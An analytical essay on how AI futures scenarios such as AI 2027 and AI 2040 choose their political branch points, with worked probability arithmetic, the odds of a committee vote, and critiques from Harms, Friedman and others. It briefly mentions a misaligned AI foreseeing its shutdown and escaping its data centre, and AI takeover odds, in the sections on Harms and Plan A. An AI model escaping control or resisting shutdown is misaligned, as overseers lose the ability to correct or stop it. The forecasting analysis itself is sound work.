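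The alignment work also has to succeed almost at once. By January 2028, about three months after the vote, OpenBrain has a training method that gives Safer-2 the intended goals. AIs do most of the thinking and all of the coding, and the authors say hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do the same work without AI. If the method had failed twice before it worked, the longer delay would have let DeepCent, which had already caught up in December, move ahead. Lifland said the authors would all agree that the people in this ending can't be very confident it will go well, because they have so little time to test their fixes.

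The transfer of computing power, which comes from a presidential decision that no model produced, also helps. The takeoff model can't show by how much, because it holds the supply of chips for training fixed. From the polls behind the supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland infer that researchers with a tenth of their computing power would work at about 40 percent of their current speed. On the same curve, two and a half times as much computing power would make research roughly 1.4 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because by this point OpenBrain has plenty of AI workers and is short mainly of chips for experiments.

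The multiplier overstates the loss because it covers only algorithmic progress. In June, when OpenBrain's multiplier was 10, overall progress was about five times faster than normal. At the same ratio, multipliers of 70 and 20 correspond to about 35 and 10 times the normal overall pace, so a month with the weaker model produces about 25 fewer months' worth of normal progress.

Diminishing returns narrow the gap further. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a field in which the cost of training a given model halves every year, until AI raises the multiplier to 100. The cost then halves every few days, but only 5 to 10 times in total before it levels off. By September OpenBrain is already close to the limits of Agent-4's design. Some of the 70 months of progress that Agent-4 could make in October would therefore add little, so OpenBrain loses less by missing it.

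Finally, nobody in the story slows AI development any further. Congress passes payments for displaced workers but no limits on AI, and neither the talks with China in December nor the doubts about Safer-4 in April lead to a pause. A different decision at any of these points could have added months or years. A six-month pause in December would have moved superintelligence to about October 2028 without changing any technical assumption. The four months therefore result from one vote and a series of later decisions not to wait.

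They are also small compared with the uncertainty in the takeoff model, whose 80 percent range spans more than 70 years. The date in the slowdown ending, April 2028, is also the model's median date without any slowdown. If a real company reached superintelligence in April 2028, no one could tell from the date alone which of the two endings was closer to the truth.

### How the newer model treats politics

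At the end of December 2025 the AI Futures Project published the AI Futures Model, which follows up on both supplements and covers timelines and takeoff together. In its three stages, AI automates coding, then automates research taste (the judgement about which experiments are worth running), and then rapidly improves its successors in an intelligence explosion. The project warns that nobody should fully trust this model or any other.

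No stage of the model includes a government, a committee or a treaty, and its forecasts are conditional on progress running as fast as technically feasible. The 2026 updates keep this design. AI 2027's front page now links to versions dated 26 January 2026, with separate inputs for Kokotajlo and Lifland. New inputs can change when AI could reach each stage, but the model doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to intervene before then.

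The condition fits AI 2027's race ending much better than its slowdown ending. In the race ending, OpenBrain continues at almost full speed after the vote, so the condition very nearly holds until superintelligence arrives. In the slowdown ending, the condition fails in October 2027, when the company deliberately gives up its fastest researcher. Running the newer model on the slowdown ending would first require deciding how long the company holds back and how much speed it gives up, both of which AI 2027 set by hand.

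## How other scenarios choose their forks

AI 2027 has two branches. In July 2026 its four forecasters published a scenario with five, and this time they chose the main branch because they want it to happen. Other groups have chosen their forks by combining yes-or-no questions, running games, or listing outcomes and writing a story for each.

### AI 2040, a branch chosen as a recommendation

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, on 9 July 2026. Thomas Larsen led the work and wrote it with Kokotajlo, Lifland, Dean, Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The AI Futures Project wrote in its launch post that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted.

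AI 2040 calls itself "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". It recommends that governments adopt Plan A and forecasts what would follow if they did, whereas AI 2027 presented its whole story as a forecast and recommended nothing.

They wrote the recommendation as a story because they think most AI policy proposals prove unworkable when somebody tries to describe in plausible detail how they would succeed. They call this test "scenario scrutiny". It can expose side effects or a step that nobody knows how to carry out. It is less useful for judging whether a government would adopt the plan, because they assume adoption at the start.

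The events that lead to the fork begin with an American election. Hamamoto (2026) sets out their order in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide for executives that he wrote with AI help and checked against the scenario and its supplements. In 2027 Congress passes an AI transparency law that changes little. By 2028 the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget, and AI is the biggest issue in the presidential campaign. In 2029 the President declares that the race to superintelligence must end and proposes international cooperation. China accepts because its leaders fear unrest, job losses and AIs that nobody controls, and also fear what America might do to them if it got superintelligence first.

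In AI 2027's race ending, the President refuses China's offer of a pause. AI 2040 depends on a president who proposes a pause and a Chinese government willing to let foreign inspectors in.

The first steps require little trust. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare their big purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. By the end of 2029 each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI computing power. Companies stop all new training in the meantime but can keep running existing models for customers. Most of the world joins within the year.

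In 2030 the members restart research under four principles: go slowly enough to be confident of safety, publish almost all AI research, let many companies and countries catch up, and keep progress reversible. For reversibility, America builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its new ones in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's centres, or force their destruction, if the deal broke down. The members pause again in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, and move on towards superintelligence in 2040.

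### The branches AI 2040 does not recommend

AI 2040 sketches four other plans the President could have chosen in 2029. Lifland compares most of them in a supplement, *Comparing Possible Plans*. The table gives his figures as Hamamoto reports them. Takeoff here means the time from an AI that automates coding to one capable of taking over.

| Plan | What the United States does | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Authors' odds that it happens |
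|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China and opens up AI research | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI projects and spends the extra lead on safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies by regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | Leaves the leading company to spend some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
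| D | Races at close to full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

The takeoff lengths and the chances of avoiding a takeover are Lifland's own medians, and he is "very much not confident" in the precise values. The last column gives the range of answers from five of the six authors.

The remaining branch is Plan S, a halt to frontier development for at least a few years. The authors think it might be better than Plan A, partly because it is simpler and so harder for regulators to get wrong. They still prefer Plan A because they expect a halt to break down within a decade or so, and by then researchers would have made less progress on safety because they had only older models to work with.

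Two of these branches continue into AI 2027's endings. AI 2040 follows Plan D as far as superintelligence, then refers readers to the race ending. For Plan C, it refers them to the slowdown ending. In 2026, the five authors therefore gave rough odds for courses close to the two results of the October vote, though in these branches the choice comes in a different year and a president makes it.

All five rate Plan D as the most likely path, but only Larsen gives it as much as 50 percent. Kokotajlo and Dean give it 30 percent, Greenblatt 28 and Lifland 25. These four therefore expect something other than a full-speed race, though they disagree on what.

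Lifland's figures also suggest that a decision like the October vote, which separates AI 2027's endings, would reduce the risk of a takeover, but an agreement with China would reduce it much more. Takeoff is only about a month longer under Plan C than under Plan D, but the chance of avoiding a takeover rises from 25 to 40 percent. Under Plan A, takeoff is six times as long as under Plan D, and the chance rises to 72 percent.

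The team now takes the darker view of AI 2027's slowdown ending. The front page of AI 2040 describes AI 2027 as a prediction of "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power".

### The odds of Plan A

Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast in late July 2026. According to the written summary by Rodriguez and Cox, the authors of AI 2040 give Plan A "or something like it" a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if it does. Multiplying the two gives the chance that Plan A happens and no catastrophe follows:

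0.05 × 0.85 ≈ 0.04, and 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.17.

This arithmetic gives about 4 to 17 percent, a range that none of the authors has published as an estimate. The calculation also applies one author's view of the danger to the whole team's range for adoption.

The supplement is more pessimistic on both counts. Its odds for Plan A are 3 to 15 percent, and Lifland's 72 percent leaves a 28 percent chance of an AI takeover. The same multiplication gives about 2 to 11 percent. Part of the gap may come from wording, since "something like" Plan A covers more futures than Plan A does, and "total catastrophe" may not include every kind of takeover. Kokotajlo had also already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, and he discussed why on a Lawfare podcast.

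The story's ending is harder to achieve than avoiding catastrophe. Lifland gives Plan A a 42 percent chance of leading to a great future if adopted. Combined with the supplement's odds of adoption, that makes the chance that Plan A is adopted and leads to a great future between 1 and 6 percent.

The deal also has to last. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, by Friedman, cites the AI 2040 authors' own estimate of a roughly 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6 percent a year. The deal would probably hold in any single year, but it would have only about an even chance of lasting the decade that the plan needs. Lifland described the same problem with choosing the most likely event month by month. AI 2040 has a visible fork in 2029 and a less visible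 one in each following year, when the deal could fail. The main story follows the path on which it survives every year.

A supplement, *Deal Decline*, covers the risk that the deal collapses. Scott Alexander, who rewrote parts of the scenario, considers this the biggest danger, according to Hamamoto. He points to New START, the US-Russian nuclear arms treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026, and to the Iran nuclear deal, which lasted barely two years.

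The Plan A team worries less about cheating than about the deal collapsing. In a reply to a reader of Mowshowitz (2026), *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a commenter writing for the team put the chance that a secret project reaches top-expert AI undetected before 2040 at around 10 percent. The commenter put the chance of the deal dissolving or badly degrading by then at about 50 percent. A secret project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal, even if its organisers had set up a competent scheme in advance to divert chips.

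### What Plan A assumes about politics

Friedman objects that a scenario can't stress-test a policy if it simply assumes the political change that the policy depends on. He thinks Plan A confuses a shared interest with a bargain that both sides would accept. Plan A gives Chinese companies access to American research and time to catch up, which would make the deal attractive to the Chinese government and probably unacceptable to the American one. If a deal instead preserved a large American lead, the Chinese government would see it as containment. Inspectors can check whether a country is complying with a deal, but they can't keep it from losing interest in the deal later.

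Friedman also doubts that either government could do what the story requires. An American president would have to direct private companies, reorganise their computing power and commit the country for a decade, but Congress controls the money, courts hear property claims, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. China's government can direct industry but is much less suited to open research and independent audits. He thinks the story gives each country the strengths of both systems.

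Mowshowitz agrees that a deal acceptable to both sides would be hard to find, but he thinks politics can change quickly under pressure, as it did during Covid. In January 2020, governments would never have considered closing most of public life, but within months they did so and handed out trillions in cash. This shows that drastic measures become possible in an emergency, but Plan A also needs rival governments to choose the same measure at the same time, which the Covid example doesn't show would happen.

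Plan A also makes different assumptions about different countries. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander writes that America "makes only good choices" in the story, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when they have reason to. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on drafts, called this "selective optimism", because readers struggle to tell which events are aspirational and which were included for realism. Mowshowitz reports that many readers had this trouble. Larsen answered by pointing to a supplement that separates the two, which AI 2027 never did for its slowdown ending.

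One reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post, asked why no branch has the American government take over the AI companies. The law allows much of this, the companies are unpopular, and in a campaign about AI the candidate with the simplest promise might win. Plan B comes close, since it merges the work of the major American companies into one project under the President's ultimate control, but the merger is meant to help the US compete with China. A takeover that voters demanded for domestic reasons could have a different outcome, perhaps a halt to AI development.

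Another critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A describes at length how governments would see all use of computing power but includes no procedures for making decisions. AI 2027 at least specified a committee with ten votes. If the members of the Consortium disagreed about whether a model was safe enough to build, the outcome would depend on rules that Plan A leaves out, and the disagreement could lead to a fork as important as the one in 2029.

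Friedman's objection is strongest on whether the plan would be adopted. It is weaker against the part that the authors offer as prediction, because a conditional forecast can be useful to an official who can bring about its condition. Kokotajlo told Axios, for its *First look* at the plan, that it is worthwhile to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

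He has since changed his mind about the order of events. In the scenario, the agreement with China comes before any serious domestic regulation. By late July, according to Rodriguez and Cox, he thought the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese developers build largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow them too. On that view, the first fork would be a decision Washington can make alone. That removes one of Friedman's difficulties but leaves those with Congress and the courts.

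### A grid of yes-or-no questions

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, July 2025) takes a more systematic approach. It presents five scenarios written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The online version, *The future of AI*, sorts them by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete. Each scenario has two paths, which makes ten endings.

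The five scenarios came from a larger grid than two questions with two answers each, which would give only four. The method, morphological analysis, involves breaking a problem into separate questions, listing the possible answers to each, combining the answers in every possible way, and discarding the combinations that make no sense.

The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI. It kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One question is whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, and another is whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival. The nine questions have 512 (2⁹) possible sets of answers.

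The team then judged the answers in pairs and triplets. It ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, for example, because governments would probably not treat AI as a top security priority unless it was improving very fast. It also dropped cases in which powerful models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it thought misuse would be more relevant to policymakers and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. It did not consider the dropped cases unlikely.

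The methodology describes four exclusions of this kind. Applied strictly, they would leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The team discussed which of the combinations left after its filtering belonged together and which were "must-have", and grouped them into about ten stories. The scenarios were therefore still chosen by people, though the grid helped them notice possibilities and made them give reasons for some omissions.

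Only two of the nine questions are directly about government decisions. One is whether America and China have both launched huge projects to beat each other to a decisive advantage through AI. The other is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, have signed a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models.

The team considered asking whether more than 70 percent of American, European and Chinese citizens want to shut AI progress down completely. It left this question out of the nine because a public backlash matters mainly by making other things more likely, such as a treaty. That is a sensible way to keep the grid small, but it removes the kind of event that sets off the vote in AI 2027. The grid shows which futures have a treaty, but not what persuaded anyone to sign it.

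The political fork in the Arms Race scenario arose outside the grid. The team started from three conditions: AI has automated AI research, America is only slightly ahead of China, and no treaty exists. At first, the team assumed the rivalry would end in acute conflict. Between September 2024 and April 2025, it collected comments from a group of 20 outside experts and its own senior fellows. Some of the feedback suggested that governments might act more cautiously and settle into a long standoff. The team considered both outcomes relevant to policy and made them the scenario's two endings.

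None of the nine questions is about whether a war breaks out, so the grid could not have produced this fork. The team had considered a question about a Chinese move against Taiwan but set it aside for the same reason as the public backlash. The finished work still includes an invasion of Taiwan, in an ending titled *Hot War*, where it disrupts the chip supply and slows the growth of computing power.

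The Centre wrote a second ending because knowledgeable people doubted the first, so its fork has a better claim to represent real disagreement than the one AI 2027 reached by working back from a desired outcome. Even so, other experts could have raised a different doubt, and the Centre chose not to assign likelihoods to any of its scenarios.

The two projects are also less independent than their methods suggest. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the Centre's outside experts. The Centre drew on Kokotajlo's 2021 story when it chose its factors, and it used AI 2027's projections of computing power as a yearly upper limit. If both projects treat a race between America and China as central, those are not two separate findings.

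The numbers in the Centre's scenarios mostly follow from the stories. The size of the largest training run initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau, where AI progress stalls, 3.25 in both Diplomacy and Arms Race, and 3.5 in Take-off, the fastest scenario. In Diplomacy, a major AI incident around the end of 2027 then slows the growth sharply. The team chose these rates to fit each plot, so they reflect how large a political shock it had in mind and are not evidence that a shock of that size is likely.

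Other forks in the set are technical. The two endings of Plateau involve very different political decisions, but they diverge on whether one training run succeeds. The leading company bets on a run with five times as much computing power as any public model has used. In one ending the run disappoints, investors leave, and society gets time to adapt. In the other it succeeds, and a rival releases a similar model that anyone can download. A research collective breaks that model's safeguards, and hackers use the uncensored versions. Governments had declined to restrict such models because their own public services relied on them. After months of attacks, the United States, the European Union and China ban the open publication of large models.

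### Forks that players choose

When a scenario is run as a game, the players can make the political decisions. In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, teams act as governments and technology companies while AI advances, and facilitators decide what their actions lead to. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games run over four years. Races between the players repeatedly made the world less stable. International agreements and the difficulty of keeping them intact also recurred, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

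The designers supply the roles, the starting position and the rules, and the players make the decisions. Those decisions may surprise the designers, as the lie detectors did in one of the AI 2027 team's exercises. The result is a collection of histories with some patterns in common.

The 43 games share a design, and perhaps some of its mistakes, so the frequency of an outcome across them is not a reliable estimate of its real-world probability. Even if players signed a treaty in half the games, that would not mean a real treaty had an even chance. If the rules make cheating easy to hide, for example, agreements will fail often, however many times people play.

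The players also differ from officials. People who join a game about AI risk have usually heard that racing is dangerous, so they may cooperate more readily. They may also take risks that no president would, because they face no voters and no real war. A player can switch policy in a minute, whereas a government may need months to get the same change through its own departments. Some of these differences make agreements more common in the game than in reality and others make them rarer, so nobody can correct for them with a fixed adjustment. Running more games would show more precisely how players behave under those rules, but it would not reduce the differences between players and governments.

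The patterns can still be useful. If agreements often fail in the same way, a negotiator has reason to check a real draft for that weakness. The AI Futures Project used tabletop exercises this way for AI 2040, along with conversations with policymakers and people at AI companies.

### One story for each outcome

A writer can also avoid choosing a branch by covering every outcome on a list. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has four scenarios for AI in 2030 that differ in how much technical progress there is. None of them depends on a particular election result or treaty. A ministry can consider what it would do at each level of progress, but it has to work out the political events itself.

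GO-Science, the British government's science office, made a similar choice in *AI Scenarios 2030*. It combined six important uncertainties into five stories but left out any policy intervention by the British government, explaining that officials are meant to test their own policies against the stories. If a story already contained a British AI law, an official could not easily use it to find out what happens without one. AI 2040 instead builds a policy into its plot, so an official who prefers another policy has to turn to one of the shorter branches.

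Polyscene, from October 2026, generates one story for each possible outcome, which avoids AI 2027's problem of deciding which results of its vote deserved an ending. But the choice of outcomes still matters. A list with "treaty" and "no treaty" doesn't distinguish a treaty that lasts from one that collapses in its third year, and by the AI 2040 team's figures that difference is a large part of the uncertainty. Giving each outcome one story can also make a 2 percent outcome look as likely as a 60 percent one.

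Each successive decision multiplies the number of possible stories. AI 2027's slowdown ending has six more political decisions after the October vote. If each had only two possible results, covering every combination would take 64 stories for that ending alone.

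## What a fork says about probability

The number of endings in a scenario doesn't show how likely each one is, though a reader could easily take AI 2027's two endings as equally likely. AI 2040 has five branches, and its authors give four of them probabilities ranging from 3 to 50 percent. Kokotajlo and colleagues explored many other branches while writing AI 2027 and published two, so the probabilities of those two can't add up to 100 percent.

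### Multiplying along the path

The slowdown ending needs at least five things to happen in order. Researchers have to find evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned (E). Somebody has to leak it (L). The government has to respond with a committee that has real power over the company (C). The committee has to vote to slow down (V), and the alignment work has to succeed in the few months that the vote buys (A). The chance of the whole path is

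P(E) × P(L | E) × P(C | E, L) × P(V | E, L, C) × P(A | E, L, C, V),

where the bar means "given that". The values below are invented to show the method and are nobody's forecast.

| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps have happened | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find evidence | 50% | 50% |
| The evidence leaks | 60% | 30% |
| A committee gets real power | 40% | 12% |
| The committee votes to slow down | 50% | 6% |
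| Alignment works in time | 40% | 2.4% |

In this example, the vote is equally likely to go either way, but the ending has only a 2.4 percent chance. If each of the five steps had an 80 percent chance, the ending would have a 33 percent chance. For the ending to reach 50 percent, each step would need a chance of about 87 percent.

Out of 100 such futures, 50 never produce the evidence, 20 produce evidence that never leaks, 18 have a leak but no committee with power, and 12 reach a vote. In six of those 12, the committee votes to carry on, as in the race ending. Most of the 100 futures match neither story, so the remaining 97.6 percent does not all belong to the race ending.

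In some of the 50 futures without evidence, the AI is misaligned and nobody notices. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider this very plausible, and these futures probably end much as the race ending does. In others, there is nothing to find because the training worked. Kokotajlo and Lifland write in a footnote that this is roughly what the companies are counting on. Most of the people they have talked to at leading AI companies don't think they will need to slow down at all.

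A product like this can be too low for two reasons. First, a forecaster might estimate each step in isolation, even though earlier steps can make later ones more likely. Evidence that frightens researchers makes a leak more likely, and a leak that angers voters makes a committee more likely, so the later probabilities should be higher than they would be on an ordinary day. Second, she might split a step into parts without giving the parts higher probabilities. If she splits "researchers find evidence" into "warning signs appear" and "researchers recognise them", she has to give each part about 71 percent to keep the original 50 percent. If she gives each part 50 percent because both feel uncertain, she halves the final probability without learning anything new.

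AI 2027 also describes only one route to a slowdown, and the probability of a political slowdown is the total across all routes. A company's leaders could read the memo and stop without any leak, or a court or a new law could stop them. In 38 of the 100 illustrative futures, researchers find evidence but no committee ever votes on it. If a quarter of those slow down by some other route, that adds 9.5 percentage points, more than the 6 from the vote.

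All of this assumes that the takeoff happens. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Patel in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that he gives a software-driven intelligence explosion within three years a 10 to 20 percent chance, and he put Kokotajlo's figure at over 50 percent. If a vote like AI 2027's can happen only in such an explosion, the 12 percent chance of reaching that vote falls to a little over 6 percent using Kokotajlo's figure and to between 1 and 2.5 percent using Erdil's. Even if they agreed about every politician involved, their estimates would differ by a factor of at least two and a half.

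### The odds the authors have given

AI 2027 gives no odds, in its text or its footnotes, for the vote or for either ending. It ranks the endings only in words. The authors wrote the race ending by following what "seemed most plausible" to them, and they call the technical assumptions behind the slowdown ending optimistic.

Kokotajlo is blunter in later interviews but gives hardly any more numbers. Rodriguez, summarizing a conversation from September 2025, reports that he expected the default course to have terrible consequences "unless we get extremely lucky". When Patel introduced him in November 2026 as someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everybody within a few years, he corrected the description. He said that unless somebody substantially slows the AI companies down, humans will probably lose control to misaligned AIs within a couple of years. That "probably" applies only if nobody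 slows the companies down, and he did not say in that answer how likely he thinks it is that somebody will.

The nearest thing to published odds comes from AI 2040, whose Plan D leads into the race ending and Plan C into the slowdown ending. Multiplying the five authors' odds for each plan by Lifland's estimate of how it would turn out gives

- Plan D followed by a takeover: 25 to 50 percent × 75 percent, or about 19 to 38 percent
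- Plan C without a takeover: 10 to 20 percent × 40 percent, or 4 to 8 percent.

On these figures, something like the race ending is nearly five times as likely as something like the slowdown ending. The ratio is rough because it applies one man's view of the danger to five people's views of politics, and an author with a low figure for one plan may have a high one for the other. The slowdown ending also requires peace with China, not just avoiding a takeover. Even so, the figures are far from even odds, and they leave more than half of the probability to futures that resemble neither ending.

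### What a 6–4 vote suggests

A margin of 6–4 looks like a close call, and it invites the thought that the decision could have gone either way. Suppose that each of the ten members decides independently and has the same chance p of voting to slow down. The chance of exactly k votes for a slowdown is then

(10 choose k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ,

where "10 choose k" is the number of ways to pick k members out of ten. Adding up the cases gives the following.

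| Each member's chance of voting to slow down | Six or more votes to slow down | A 5–5 tie | Four or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 17% | 20% | 63% |
| 50% | 38% | 25% | 38% |
| 60% | 63% | 20% | 17% |

If ten committee members vote independently and each is equally likely to vote for or against a slowdown, they tie a quarter of the time, and AI 2027 has no rule for ties. If a tie means that the company carries on as before, a slowdown passes only 38 percent of the time. Changes in how likely each member is to support a slowdown can also produce much larger changes in the chance that it passes. A few bad headlines might move each member from 40 to 60 percent, which would raise the chance of a slowdown from 17 to 63 percent.

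In a real committee, one 6–4 vote would be weak evidence about the members. Exactly six of ten would vote to slow down 25 percent of the time if each had a 60 percent chance of doing so, and 11 percent of the time if each had a 40 percent chance. Someone who had considered the two chances equally likely should now favor 60 percent by a little over 2 to 1. The vote in AI 2027 does not justify even that shift, because the authors chose the margin along with the result.

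The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that members vote independently. All ten read the same newspaper story, hear the same briefing and worry about the same Chinese rival, so events could push them all the same way. Suppose that half the time they are alarmed and each has an 80 percent chance of voting to slow down, and half the time they are calm and each has a 20 percent chance. The average is still 50 percent, but a slowdown now passes 49 percent of the time instead of 38, because ties almost disappear. The chance of a 6–4 split, in either direction, falls from 41 percent to about 9 percent. A committee shaken by a scandal would more likely vote 8–2 or 9–1.

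Shared pressure matters most when the members lean against slowing down. If members have a 40 percent chance, on average, of voting for a slowdown and decide independently, it passes 17 percent of the time. If a shared mood puts everyone's chance at either 70 or 10 percent, with the same average, it passes 42 percent of the time, because sceptical members can all get frightened in the same week. So the chance of a slowdown passing depends more on what happens in the days before the committee meets than on who sits on it.

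Pressure can also come from the other direction, and it may need to reach only one person. President Trump had an order ready for a voluntary system to vet AI models, but he called off the ceremony hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already travelling to Washington. According to The Decoder, calls from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and his former adviser David Sacks, who warned that reviews could slow AI development, were decisive. A president who can be persuaded overnight is like the extreme case of shared pressure, in which all ten votes always go the same way.

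### Max Harms on the slowdown ending

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of AI takeover, reviewed the scenario month by month in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, speaking only for himself. He thinks only the race ending is realistic. He considers the slowdown ending an exercise in hope that contains "wildly optimistic miracles", and he suspects he finds it even less realistic than its authors do.

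He gives reasons for doubt at nearly every step of the path. He expects plenty of warning signs, including AIs that try to escape their data centres, but thinks they will be ambiguous enough for people in power to learn to ignore them. When the leak comes, he expects serious people to call the newspaper hyperbolic. He points out that if 20 percent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, the vast majority still aren't taking it seriously. He doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would worry much about misalignment, because leaders who are used to managing people will ask for better oversight rather than a different kind of mind. He also argues that Agent-4 would have read AI 2027, so it would see the shutdown coming and escape first.

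Harms gives no numbers. But if "miracle" means something like a 20 percent chance, five in a row come to about 1 in 3,000.

Harms's point about the poll is weak, because the poll asks people to pick a single problem. Someone who answers "the economy" may still be alarmed about AI, and in the story 20 percent is enough to put AI at the top of the list. His doubts about the leaders are better founded, though he calls them tentative. In AI 2027 the chief executive proposes exactly the response Harms predicts, which is to add monitoring and continue at nearly full speed, and in one ending he gets his way.

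He thought it "very wrong" to give one company a lead of three months or more over its American rivals, and that objection has held up. In Veld's later scenario, the AI Futures Project puts two strong competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, one month behind OpenBrain, because the real field looked like that at the start of 2026. A company with a one-month lead that spends a few months on a safer design falls behind its American rivals, even without counting China. The committee would have to restrain three companies, and each could point to the other two as its reason not to stop. That lowers both the chance of the vote and the chance that it achieves anything.

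Harms finds the race ending more realistic than the good one, but he does not expect it to happen as written. He thinks a blockade of Taiwan is fairly likely by August 2027, and he expects tighter competition, more public confusion, and possibly a president running for a third term. He finds the general course realistic, in which competition continues and humans lose control. Many different sequences of events lead there, whereas the good outcome in AI 2027 needs one particular sequence, and this difference supports his ranking better than any single doubt about the plot.

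### Plausible steps and an implausible whole

Harms also argues that both endings suffer from what psychologists call the planning fallacy, because they were built step by step, always from the most plausible next event. People who plan a renovation similarly imagine each stage going roughly as it should, and then the whole job takes twice as long. Harms says that surprises such as chip tariffs, a terrorist attack, a war or an unexpected act of Congress do happen, and that they can delay AI by much more than they can speed it up. Lifland had made a similar point about improbable events. Harms adds that leaving them out tends to make a forecast too early, and he includes firm regulation among the possible causes of delay.

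A scenario can be unlikely even if each step is likely. If twenty steps each have a 90 percent chance, given the ones before, the chance that all of them happen is about 12 percent. A reader who finds every paragraph of AI 2027 plausible can therefore end up believing a quite unlikely story, especially since people in experiments often rate a detailed story as more probable than a vaguer claim it contains.

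Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that prediction at this level is an impossible task and compare it to forecasting the course of a third world war. They argue that making concrete predictions and inviting public disagreement lets people see years later who was right. In his Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo said that people who have no plan and expect to muddle through should also have to describe what muddling through looks like, and that it may look like AI 2027.

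Harms's review is good evidence for this defence. For late 2025, he objects to the scenario having a single leading company. For late 2026, he writes "Full agreement." For September 2027, he thinks Agent-4 arrives too early, and he expects it to escape once it does arrive. If AI 2027 had given only a probability of doom, Harms could have replied with his own, and neither side would have learned that they disagree about whether an AI would stay in its data centre.

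The reply shows that a detailed story is useful, but not that it is likely. It is also weaker for the vote than for the events around it, because the scenario gives no reasoning for the result that a critic could dispute. Real events cannot easily test the result either, because if no company ever faces such a committee, nobody will learn how it would have voted.

### The climate scientists' dispute

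Climate researchers have argued over the same problem. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions, which differed in population, economic growth and technology. None of them assumed new climate policies, and the panel declined to say which were more likely.

Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, argued in *Nature* in 2001 that officials need odds to judge how serious a danger is, and that if experts don't supply them, people who know less will make up their own. He also showed that the apparent chance of severe warming depended heavily on which scenarios and climate sensitivity estimates one combined. Treating every scenario as equally likely is itself a judgement about probability, and nobody had defended it.

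Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal that year. They wrote that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated measurements, but future emissions depend on what societies choose, and the century can't be repeated. They argued that assigning probabilities to the scenarios would present opinion as knowledge and hide how uncertain the future is.

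Later events supported Schneider's prediction about readers. A newer set of scenarios included one with very high emissions, known as RCP8.5, again without a probability. Many studies treated it as "business as usual", the world's course if nobody acted. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters, writing in *Nature* in 2020, asked their colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one. They wrote that RCP8.5 was originally meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, and that reaching it would require roughly a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. They expected about 3°C of warming under the policies of the time, well below what RCP8.5 implies.

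Alexander advised reading AI 2027 as an 80th percentile fast scenario. RCP8.5 lacked that kind of label, so AI 2027 does better than the climate scenarios at showing how likely its dates are. But the label covers only speed, and AI 2027 does no better than they did at showing how likely its political events are.

Grübler and Nakićenović's argument is strongest for a political fork, because the people making the choice can read the forecast. A committee member needs to know what would follow from each vote, and gains nothing from hearing that she has a 40 percent chance of voting to slow down. But a hospital administrator in Ohio or a minister in a country with no AI companies can't influence the vote and has to prepare for its result, so the odds matter a great deal to both. Schneider was right about readers like these, who are far more common.

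Sarma and colleagues take a position between the two camps. They advise planners to set aside arguments over precise probabilities and concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to prepare for, as defence ministries do with an attack on Taiwan. This helps planners choose which scenarios to think about, but it is less help in deciding how much to spend, because a ministry with ten such scenarios and one budget has to weigh them against each other.

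### Conditional trees

A forecaster can arrange the questions as a tree to estimate the odds at a fork without predicting the whole future. The probability of each answer depends on the answers above it, and the probabilities of all the branches must add up to 100 percent. The five-step path above is one branch of such a tree, and a full tree would also include the futures in which a step fails.

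Trees are good for finding out which forks matter. Suppose that a forecaster thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an internal safety warning from a leading AI company becomes public next year. If it does, she gives a binding slowdown 20 percent, and if it doesn't, 5 percent. Her overall figure is

0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.095,

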